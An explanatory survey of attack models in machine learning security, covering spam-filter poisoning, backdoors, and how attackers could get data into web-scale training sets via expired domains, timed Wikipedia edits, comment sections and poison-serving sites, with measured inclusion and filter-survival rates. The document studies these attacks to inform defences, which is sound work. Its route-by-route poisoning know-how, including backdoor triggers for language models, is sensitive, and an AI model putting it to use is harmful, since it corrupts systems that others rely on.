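# Attack models in machine learning security: which limits on an attacker's data and perturbations are realistic

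## What an attack model states and why robustness claims need one

An attack model (security researchers more often say "threat model") is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Machine learning researchers use it to measure robustness, the ability of a learning system to keep working while someone deliberately interferes with its training data or with the inputs it receives later. Much of the early work, in the 2000s, concerned worm detectors and spam filters, and the same questions now arise for image classifiers and large language models. Much of the disagreement in the field is about which attack models are realistic, including which attackers exist and what their corrupted data has to look like.

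Gmail's spam filter is a useful example because it has real attackers. The filter learns in part from users' reports of which messages are spam and which are not. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spam groups that reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to change what the filter lets through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

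Calling this filter robust could mean that it still catches most spam after a wave of false reports, or that no spammer can get one chosen campaign through, which is much harder to promise. The claim could also be about legitimate mail, or about spam reworded to get past a filter already in use, an attack that doesn't involve false reports. Each of these claims also has to specify an attacker, because defending against a spammer with ten accounts is a different problem from defending against one with ten thousand. Bursztein suggests, among other remedies, capping how many examples each user can contribute, but that works only as long as accounts are hard to get, and he also describes busy black-market forums that sell them.

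### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

A spam filter is a classifier, a function that takes an input x (an email) and returns a label y (spam or legitimate). A training algorithm fits the classifier to a training set, a collection of labeled inputs, using a loss that measures how bad each prediction is. For a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, a common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), where θ is the model's adjustable parameters. This loss is zero when the model puts x on the correct side of its decision boundary with enough margin (y⟨θ, x⟩ ≥ 1), and it grows as the model gets x more wrong. The goal is to perform well on new inputs. The test loss L(θ) is the average loss over fresh examples from the true distribution, and the test error is the share of fresh examples that the model mislabels.

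Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The false reports to Gmail are an example. Evasion alters an input at test time, once the model is in use, without interfering with training. Bursztein also describes an evasion attack. A spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments, so they added an invisible first one full of reputable domain names for the filter to read.

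A backdoor attack alters both training data and test inputs. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples, and later adds the same pattern to an input to set off the behaviour the model learned from those examples. In BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, the trigger was a small patch, and the attackers changed the labels of the patched training images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs.

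### The poisoning game

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, set out poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The defender collects n clean points from the true distribution.
2. The attacker looks at them and adds εn poisoned points, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the attacker's resources.
3. The defender trains on the mixture and obtains a model θ̂.
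4. Fresh data from the true distribution determine the test loss L(θ̂), which the attacker wants high and the defender wants low.

With 10,000 clean points and ε = 0.03, the attacker gets 300 points.

These rules contain assumptions about the world. The attacker can add points but can't change existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that systems constantly take in new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, whereas changing stored data would require breaking into the system first. The attacker also knows the clean data and the defender's algorithm, a generous assumption that is made because secrecy is a poor basis for security.

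Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use a wider game. Their attacker picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data on which the model is judged. An attacker who uses only the second is doing evasion, and one who uses both can plant and trigger a backdoor. For evasion, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common way to keep score:

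average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) < r of loss(f(x′), y) ]

Here f is the trained model, d measures how different two inputs are, and r is the largest change the attacker can make. The formula gives the average loss when every test input is replaced with the worst version the attacker could submit.

### The parts of an attack model

Carlini and colleagues divide an attack model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For poisoning, it helps to split capabilities further into access (where the attacker can touch the system), budget (how much data the attacker controls) and the points the attacker can use. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) formalizes these points as a set of permissible poisons, such as images within a small distance of clean ones, and the attacker searches this set for the most harmful choice. At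 test time, the equivalent is the perturbation set, the set of altered inputs the attacker can substitute for a given one.

For example, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). The table compares their attack model with the one in the poisoning game.

| Part | Nelson and colleagues, dictionary attack | Steinhardt and colleagues |
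|---|---|---|
| Goal | Block so much legitimate mail that the victim gives up on the filter | Raise the overall test loss |
| Knowledge | As little as the victim's language | The clean data and the defender's algorithm |
| Access | Send mail on which the victim later trains | Add training points |
| Budget | 0.1% to 10% of training messages | εn points |
| Allowed points | Any body text, no free choice of headers, always labelled spam | Any point, though the defender may discard outliers |

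The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary, and the victim correctly labels them as spam. This raises the scores of words found in legitimate mail, because SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a rare word that occurs in two legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. Adding 101 attack emails to the training set raises it to about 0.98. The score of a common word, found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,500 spam messages, rises only from 0.43 to 0.44. But most emails contain a few rare words, as Huang and colleagues point out, and these are enough for the attack to work. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the best practical version of the attack, which took its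 word list from Usenet newsgroups, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

The 1% is a share of messages, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their attack emails are very long. When those emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. An attacker who controls a tiny share of the messages can therefore supply most of the words.

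### What attackers want

The standard vocabulary for attacks comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, who sort them along three axes:

- Influence. A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the model already makes.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through, and an availability attack gets harmless ones blocked or otherwise denies service.
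- Specificity. A targeted attack is after a particular input, while an indiscriminate attack is after a broad class of them. This is really a spectrum.

The axes are independent, so there are eight classes. The false reports to Gmail were causative integrity attacks. Barreno and colleagues describe a subtler attack of the same kind, in which a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages look the same to a filter that only checks which words occur. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is a causative availability attack. Rewording spam to get it past an already trained filter is an exploratory integrity attack. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble usually has easier ways to do it than an exploratory availability attack. One example of such an attack is a spammer forging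 the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox.

The meanings of "availability" and "integrity" have shifted over time. For Barreno and colleagues, an availability attack usually works through false positives. NIST uses the term for poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, and classifies targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity attacks.

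*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives a more useful way to separate poisoning goals. It describes each goal by two sets of inputs, those on which the attacker wants to make the model's predictions worse and those on which the attacker wants to leave them unchanged.

| Goal | Damage | Leave intact |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | All inputs | Nothing |
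| Targeted | A few inputs chosen in advance | Everything else |
| Subpopulation | A group of similar inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen | Everyone outside the group |
| Backdoor | Any input with the trigger added | All inputs without the trigger |

The kind of damage, listed in the right-hand column, determines whether anyone notices the attack. Indiscriminate damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, and the other kinds mostly don't. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Jagielski and colleagues added 126 training points and raised the error on one subpopulation to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to that of the clean model. A guarantee on average test error gives little protection against this, because if a group makes up 1% of the data, a model can fail on every member of it and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy.

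Some groups are also easier to attack than others. The visual article *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* reports attacks on thousands of subpopulations in a US census dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified at least half of the group. This took 1,490 poisoned points for people who had never married but only 281 for divorced craft and repair workers, though the clean model had classified both groups perfectly. A claim that a model is robust to subpopulation attacks is therefore incomplete without a description of the subpopulations it covers.

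### The form of a robustness claim

Put together, a robustness claim has this form:

for every attack a in the set A, L(θ̂ₐ) ≤ b

where θ̂ₐ is the model that results when the attacker carries out a. The set A is what the attack model permits, and b is the worst result the defender is willing to accept. (For evasion the model stays the same and the attack changes the test inputs, but the form of the claim is the same.) The attacker's goal decides which loss goes on the left.

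A robustness claim can't be tested without A, the set of attacks it covers. Carlini and colleagues observe that defences without an attack model tend to be either impossible to falsify or trivial to falsify. Once A is specified, a single attack inside it that pushes the loss above b refutes the claim, but an attack outside it does not, however damaging it is. This distinction is needed to tell a false claim from a true claim about the wrong attacks. For example, if a defence is claimed to withstand changes of up to a certain size under one measure of distance, a successful attack under a different measure is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim.

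It is hard to show that a defence works against every attack in A. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that success against known attacks can't rule out failure against a new one, which is the reason for certificates, proofs that cover all of A at once. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence for SpamBayes that measures how much each message harms a small trial filter and throws out the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against emails designed to block one particular future message, because their effect may not show up on the mail the defender already has. That small experiment supported a claim of robustness to dictionary attacks, but a claim of robustness to poisoning in general would have been false.

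A claim can also hold for every attack in A and still be of little use if A leaves out what real attackers do. In the SpamBayes attack model, every attack email is labelled "spam". The Gmail attackers labelled spam as legitimate, so a filter could withstand every attack in that model and still fail against theirs.

At the other extreme, A allows every attack, and no defender can meet the claim. An attacker who controls a spam filter's whole training set can swap every label, and the defender cannot distinguish the result from honest data in a world where spam and legitimate mail had changed places.

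Some robustness claims cannot hold in general even if the attacker controls only a small share of the training data. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li showing that an attacker with arbitrary control over a share β of the training examples can, in general, stop a learner from getting its error down to e whenever β ≥ e/(1 + e). For an error of 5%, that is a little under 4.8% of the data. This is a worst case over all possible data, and a learner can do better on some datasets. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats unconstrained attackers as a sanity check for an evaluation, which seems the right use for them, since they can typically get past any defence.

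The narrow A in the SpamBayes work was sensible for the filter's users. Huang and colleagues explain that individuals and small organisations ran the filter on their own mail, which they had no motive to mislabel. They add in a footnote that many users of web-based mail may be malicious. The same restriction would be badly wrong for a filter deployed there.

When in doubt, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker, as is usual in computer security. This is safe in one sense, because a bound that holds for a large A also holds for every smaller set inside it. But changes that harden an algorithm against the worst case generally make it less effective on average, and Huang and colleagues warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) addresses the opposite mistake, which is to set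 artificial limits that make a defence look stronger than it is. One of its examples is a cap on the attacker's computing time. A defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A limit belongs in A when something in the deployment enforces it. The rule about labels for SpamBayes depended on who its users were, and a cap on reports per user for Gmail depends on what it costs to get another account.

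## How an attacker gets data into a training set

The poisoning game adds the attacker's εn points to the training set without specifying how a real attacker would get them there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observe that hundreds of papers assume an attacker who can already modify the data, and study how much harm follows or how to prevent it. They suggest that the lack of attention to how attackers gain this access is one reason they knew of no real attack on a dataset collected from the web at the time.

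How an attacker gets data into the training set also determines much of the rest of the attack model. For example, an attacker who files false spam reports can choose labels, and one who buys an old web address can choose images but not their captions, which already exist.

| Route | What the attacker controls | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts and feedback | Label or rating, timing, often the text; volume up to the number of accounts | Whether and how heavily the operator trains on the input |
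| Expired domains in a dataset's index | The image, for as long as the attacker keeps the domain | The caption, the list of addresses, who downloads the dataset and when |
| Wikipedia edits before a snapshot | Text and timing | How long the edit stays up; limits on editing cap the volume |
| Public comment sections | The text of the comment, and how many to post | The rest of the page, moderation, crawling and filtering |
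| The attacker's own site | Every word on every page, and the number of pages | Whether a crawler visits and whether a developer keeps the pages |
| Hired annotation work | Labels or preferences, sometimes text | Which items arrive, and how many |

### Accounts, feedback and hired annotators

The oldest of these routes is user feedback, which spammers used when they reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam". Another well-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites Tay as evidence that live interaction with users can quickly redirect a model's behaviour. This route exists only where an operator feeds what users type or click back into the system, so the operator can close it by not learning from users.

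Companies pay people to label examples, or to compare two answers from a language model (a model trained to predict text) so that later training favours the better one. A dishonest hired annotator sets the label directly, which most outsiders on the web can't do. But the employer picks the items and can give the same one to several people to see whether they agree.

There is little evidence on attacks through annotators. Hershkovitz's memorandum lists annotation pipelines as a possible entry point, but none of its four main cases involves an annotator. The closest measurement is in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They ran a published set of poisoned preference data, in which a trigger word unlocks harmful answers, through standard text filters. The shares of poisoned examples and their clean counterparts that passed the filters differed by at most 6.4 percentage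 points. However, these filters are designed to clean up web pages, so the result is weak evidence about the checks an annotation company might run on its own staff.

### Expired domains

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and anyone who wants to train on them has to download the pictures. LAION-400M, for example, lists addresses and captions for about 408 million pictures. Some of the domain names lapse between the day the maintainers compile the list and the day someone uses it. Anyone can buy a lapsed domain and choose what later downloaders receive from it.

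Carlini and colleagues calculated that, by buying expired domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. Older datasets tended to be easier targets because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000, because its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses.

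The attack only affects people who download the dataset after the purchase. To find out whether anyone still does, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions, which serve as labels in these datasets, but can look for domains to buy whose pictures already have useful captions. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second version, which aimed to get a chosen picture flagged as unsafe for work, succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attack model that assumes no control over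 labels can therefore understate the threat when the attacker can choose from hundreds of millions of existing labels.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain fit the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in the domains they checked from LAION-400M.

The defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers' warning. But checking hashes also excludes images with harmless changes, and website owners often resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images just mentioned, which date from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A downloader that rejected every mismatch would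 lose 1.8 million images to stop an attack that nobody has seen. That may be why three large datasets released after the warning came without hashes.

### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

An attacker can get text into a training set through a Wikipedia edit that is online only briefly. Developers generally train on one of the site's periodic snapshots, not on the live pages. Editors tend to revert vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is up when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

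Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot process was regular enough for them to predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. Using these predictions and 18 months of records on how fast editors undo changes, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia would make it into a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The smaller Wikipedias were often easier to poison because their snapshots run on a more predictable schedule. All these figures are estimates from public logs, as the researchers made no edits themselves.

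Poisoning 6.5% of English Wikipedia would mean editing every article at the right moment during a snapshot that takes about a day, and the researchers say that rate limits and bans would likely prevent anything on that scale. For an attacker targeting one article, 6.5% probably underestimates the chance of success, because it assumes a single attempt and a determined attacker could keep re-editing.

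The effect of poisoning Wikipedia depends on how much of the training set comes from it. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for language models. Even if an attacker managed to poison 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents, only about one in 23,000 documents in the full dataset would be poisoned. Datasets in languages other than English tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so they are more exposed.

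Carlini and colleagues calculate that holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

### Comment sections

Most of the text in a modern training set comes from many websites, not from Wikipedia or any other single site. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker can't buy or edit a large part of the web, but many pages let strangers add text at the bottom.

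Graf and colleagues estimate how often such text would reach a training set. Their attacker is an ordinary web user with software for posting comments automatically. It doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect, and it has no access to the developer's data or systems. The quantity of interest is the inclusion probability, the chance that content an attacker places on the web ends up in a final training set. They split it into three factors:

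P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

They measured each factor in turn.

1. Injectable. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
2. Captured. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poison, in the form of short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total. They then ran a standard tool that extracts the main text of a page and discards menus and other clutter. The poison survived 71.9% of the time.
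3. Not filtered. They applied the filters that produced Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites let through 28.8% of the pages. A filter for English kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a classifier that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, these come to 5.5%.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction says 0.15%, but the measured factors give 0.13%.)

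An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the final dataset has to try about n/p pages, where p is the inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues use n = 250, the number of documents Souly and colleagues (2025) used to plant backdoors in language models. With p = 0.13%, the attacker has to try about 190,000 pages. With the 0.15% given in the introduction, the number is about 167,000.

Only 3.4% of the 190,000 pages have comments, so an attacker who tried them all would post about 6,300 comments, which is a modest job for a spammer with automated tools.

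But the 3.4% overstates the attacker's access, because it counts all pages where comments appear, including those that don't let just anyone post. In a larger scan, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. If only those pages count and the other factors stay the same, the inclusion probability drops to about 0.03%, and the attacker has to go through some 820,000 pages to place its 6,300 comments. Moderators and spam filters would remove some of those comments, but the experiment couldn't measure this because it put the poison where an approved comment already was. Posting on real sites would have risked harming people, so the researchers only checked that automated posting worked on a test copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default settings.

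The 0.13% figure may be too low for a careful attacker, because it is an average over pages chosen at random, and an attacker could choose pages that are more likely to pass the filters. Survival depends mostly on the page, since the filters score whole pages and a few dozen words rarely change whether a page passes. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not significantly more often than the poisoned versions. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the poison over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, and survival didn't improve significantly.

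Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. To reach that 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that accepts comments. The figure is better read as the amount of data open to attack than as the amount an attacker is likely to poison.

The estimate also depends on one developer's filters and one public crawl. The large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, so the probability for their models could be higher or lower.

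#### Why advertisements don't work

An attacker can pay an advertising network to place content on huge numbers of pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than a million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement only loads when a browser runs the page's code and Common Crawl saves pages without running it.

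They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most ad slots now filled, but 75.9% of them loaded in a separate frame whose contents don't become part of the page's text. About 5.6% added text to the page, but none of it was written by an advertiser. Two thirds of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray program code. An attack model in which the attacker gets text into a dataset by buying ordinary programmatic ads is therefore unrealistic, at least for crawlers that work like these.

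### Sites built to feed crawlers

By 2026, people were openly trying to poison training data, mostly as a protest against AI companies.

The most direct attempt to get faulty data into training sets is Poison Fountain, a web service that went public in January 2026. It generates faulty text and code, which its operators ask website owners to pass on to visiting crawlers. The project's stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Other activists run crawler tarpits, such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, both released in January 2025, which answer a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time and bandwidth, but their pages can also end up in a dataset.

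A site owner has more control than any other attacker on the web, because the owner writes the whole page and can make as many pages as they like. When Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit after 1,500 requests. On a comparable site made of real text, the crawler ran out of addresses after 395 requests. However, the owner can't make anyone collect the pages or keep them.

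To check whether anyone had done this, Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for addresses where people said they were serving such material, and found eight public ones. They then downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from those addresses in the first half of 2026 and verified the contents.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
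| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| The other five addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The five failures had ordinary causes. One site blocked AI crawlers. Another built its pages in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved them without their content. A third served only error messages about too many requests, and a fourth served normal blog posts. The fifth, the only independent Poison Fountain deployment on the list, never appeared in the crawl. All three sources that reached Common Crawl belong to the people who made the tools, so there is no evidence yet that a volunteer's copy has done so.

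The total of 564 leaves out two sites run by Iocaine's developer, from which Common Crawl holds another 4,353 documents. Zhang and colleagues excluded them because neither site appeared in the Reddit posts they studied. The total is therefore a minimum, and a search that didn't start from Reddit might well find more.

A page captured by Common Crawl may still be filtered out before it reaches a training set. FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, consists of Common Crawl pages that passed a series of filters. It ends in June 2025, so of the three sources only Nepenthes could be in it. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of the relevant crawls, which had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. They found one Nepenthes page, about what they expected, since their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages.

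Few people seem to be doing this. Only 4.6% of the 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI that Zhang and colleagues identified concerned data poisoning of this kind. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the forum devoted to it.

### What the filters remove

Poison Fountain's output is meant to read normally but be wrong. Three annotators checked 322 samples by hand and found errors in 68% of them. One sample was a program that did the opposite of what it should, and another was a baseball news item that mentioned a team that doesn't exist.

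Zhang and colleagues then put 1,003 samples of its code through the published filtering steps for StarCoder2, a model that writes code. These steps remove duplicates, automatically generated files and files with an odd layout. Of the samples, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The share of samples with errors hardly changed, from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after. This is strong evidence that the filters don't screen out wrong code, but weaker evidence that wrong code gets into the training set. StarCoder2's training data comes from code repositories, not web crawls, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository. A tool for doing that exists, but the researchers didn't measure its results.

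Text is harder to get through filters, and the outcome depends heavily on which filters are used. The table shows the percentage of documents that passed three public filtering pipelines.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

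Only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages are in English, and all three pipelines discard other languages, so the results don't show that FineWeb and C4 keep poison more readily than real pages. Among pages that pass the language check, 33.2% survive FineWeb and 46.8% survive C4.

The last row is the most informative. Poison Fountain's text mostly looks like technical documentation, and FineWeb's filters removed nearly all of what they caught under one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Manuals full of numbers and symbols also break that rule. The filters therefore removed the false documentation because it resembled documentation, and they removed an even larger share of the true documentation.

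Format had a similar effect on the tarpits. The blogger's home-made maze passed FineWeb's filters 69.1% of the time, far more often than Nepenthes, although its text was just as meaningless. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the maze's page layout around their own text, 91.9% passed. When they removed only the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, the rate fell to 16.4%.

Classifiers trained to recognise good writing did no better at spotting errors. The one used for DCLM scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Almost none of the poison survives the full DCLM pipeline, but that is because earlier rules remove it. A defender can't count on these classifiers to stop well-written text that contains errors, because they are built to remove junk and their designers have never claimed that they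 check facts.

Some developers now also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This changes which kinds of poison are realistic. For each of four attacks, Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase between 257 and 310 poisoned pages that had already passed the filters.

| What the attacker planted | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
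| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| The harmful answers themselves | 70.0% |
| A claim that one product is better than a rival | 65.3% |

Rewriting a passage keeps its meaning but discards its exact wording. This hinders a backdoor, which depends on a particular string of characters recurring in the data. It is much less effective against a false claim written in fluent English, because a good paraphrase preserves the claim.

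### Reaching a training set and changing a model

A poisoned document can be in a dataset without changing how a model trained on that dataset behaves, and most real cases do not show such a change.

Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material they found. Their 564 documents aren't comparable to the 250 that sufficed for a backdoor, because those 250 all trained the model to do the same thing. Most of the 564 are nonsense from a maze, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Each Poison Fountain error that the annotators confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 collected documents, because the service generates new text for every request. This makes the poison hard to trace and probably also weak, since a model is never trained on the same falsehood twice. Enough scattered errors might still make a model worse at programming, but that would take far more material than anyone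 has found in a training set so far.

The controlled experiments come closer to a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with images that an attacker could have bought control of, but they swapped the images on their own machines. Graf and colleagues trained small language models on poisoned text written in the style of comments and shifted which of two brands the models favoured. This effect mostly faded in larger models after further training. In neither experiment did an attacker put data on the live web, wait for a developer to collect it, and get the intended result.

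Some apparent cases of poisoned training data do not involve training. In June 2026, for example, the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President J.D. Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traces this partly to a Reddit group that makes up stories for AI systems to repeat, a favourite being that Vance had died of rabies. By August, *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reported that one such group had 46,000 members and described the episode as poisoning a language model.

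DuckDuckGo's search tool, however, uses models from other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, to summarise what it finds on the web. The simplest explanation is that it found the jokes and summarised them. In that case the attackers only needed their pages to rank high enough in search results, and did not need to get them into a training set. The false answer would last only as long as the pages kept turning up, whereas a false claim learned in training could persist after the original page had gone.

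The same page can reach a chatbot by either path, which makes real campaigns difficult to classify. In a memorandum, Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that placed manipulated material on the open web, including in several language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz warns that developers may scrape this material into training data or a chatbot may retrieve it while answering a question. If a chatbot then repeats one of the network's claims, the answer alone doesn't show which happened. To attribute the answer to training, an investigator would have to ask again with the chatbot's web access switched off and, ideally, find the page in the training data, which few companies publish.

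## Adding, deleting, replacing and relabelling: the formal corruption models

The attackers in the last section could change the data in different ways. A commenter can add text, the buyer of an expired domain can replace pictures, and a dishonest annotator can change labels. Statisticians and learning theorists have formal models for these kinds of corruption, and a proof of robustness often covers only one model.

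The models also differ in timing. A sample-oblivious attacker fixes the corruption before the clean sample exists, while a sample-adaptive attacker sees the sample first. In principle, seeing the sample helps the attacker little if the defender can collect far more data than the learning algorithm uses, but many defenders can't collect that much.

### Six ways to corrupt a sample

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) brings the main models together. In the table, D is the true distribution, S is a clean sample of independent draws from D, and η (eta) is the attacker's share of all the data the defender receives. The ε of the poisoning game was instead the ratio of the attacker's points to the clean ones. Adding 300 points to 10,000 clean ones makes ε 3% and η about 2.9%.

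| Model | What the defender receives | What the attacker sees first |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | n independent draws from (1 − η)D + ηE, where the attacker picks the distribution E | Nothing from the sample |
| Malicious noise | n points in sequence, each a draw from D with probability 1 − η and otherwise the attacker's choice | Earlier points only |
| Additive poisoning | S ∪ P, where S has (1 − η)n clean points and the attacker picks the ηn points in P | All of S |
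| Deletion (subtractive contamination) | S without a set R of up to ηn points | All of S |
| Strong contamination | S without R, plus P, where R and P have the same size, at most ηn | All of S |
| Label-only noise | S with new labels on up to ηn points | All of S, or nothing in the agnostic version |

Huber contamination, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, fits poison that someone mass-produces without looking at the rest of the dataset. Poison Fountain comes close, because its freshly generated documents resemble independent draws from one distribution E. Fake reviews that an attacker balances against each other, say to average exactly four stars, fit less well because they aren't independent. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines a slightly stronger "sample-oblivious" attacker, who still writes all the bad points in advance but can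 coordinate them.

Malicious noise, from a 1985 paper by Leslie Valiant, fits some kinds of paid data work. An employer who assigns writing tasks at random will give a share η of them to dishonest workers, who may have seen earlier entries but can't see later ones.

Additive poisoning is the same as the poisoning game, and it fits a public dataset that still accepts contributions. Deletion gets less attention, but examples are easy to find. Someone can delete data points by reporting posts until moderators take them down. Researchers also deleted points when they bought expired domains and returned error messages, because later downloads lacked the pictures hosted there.

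Strong contamination, which learning theorists call nasty noise, fits an intruder with write access to the stored data. Label-only noise fits hired annotators, because the employer picks the items and the annotator supplies only the labels. Its sample-oblivious version is agnostic noise, in which the labels come from a function g that disagrees with the true labelling f on at most a share η of inputs:

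Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ η

### Adding data versus changing it

Steinhardt and colleagues limited their attacker to adding points because changing stored data requires a break-in. This is a good reason to treat adding as the default, but it only covers data that the defender stores. The buyer of an expired domain can replace a picture in LAION-400M without a break-in. Published hashes mostly restore the add-only assumption, though an attacker could still delete pictures by making them fail the check.

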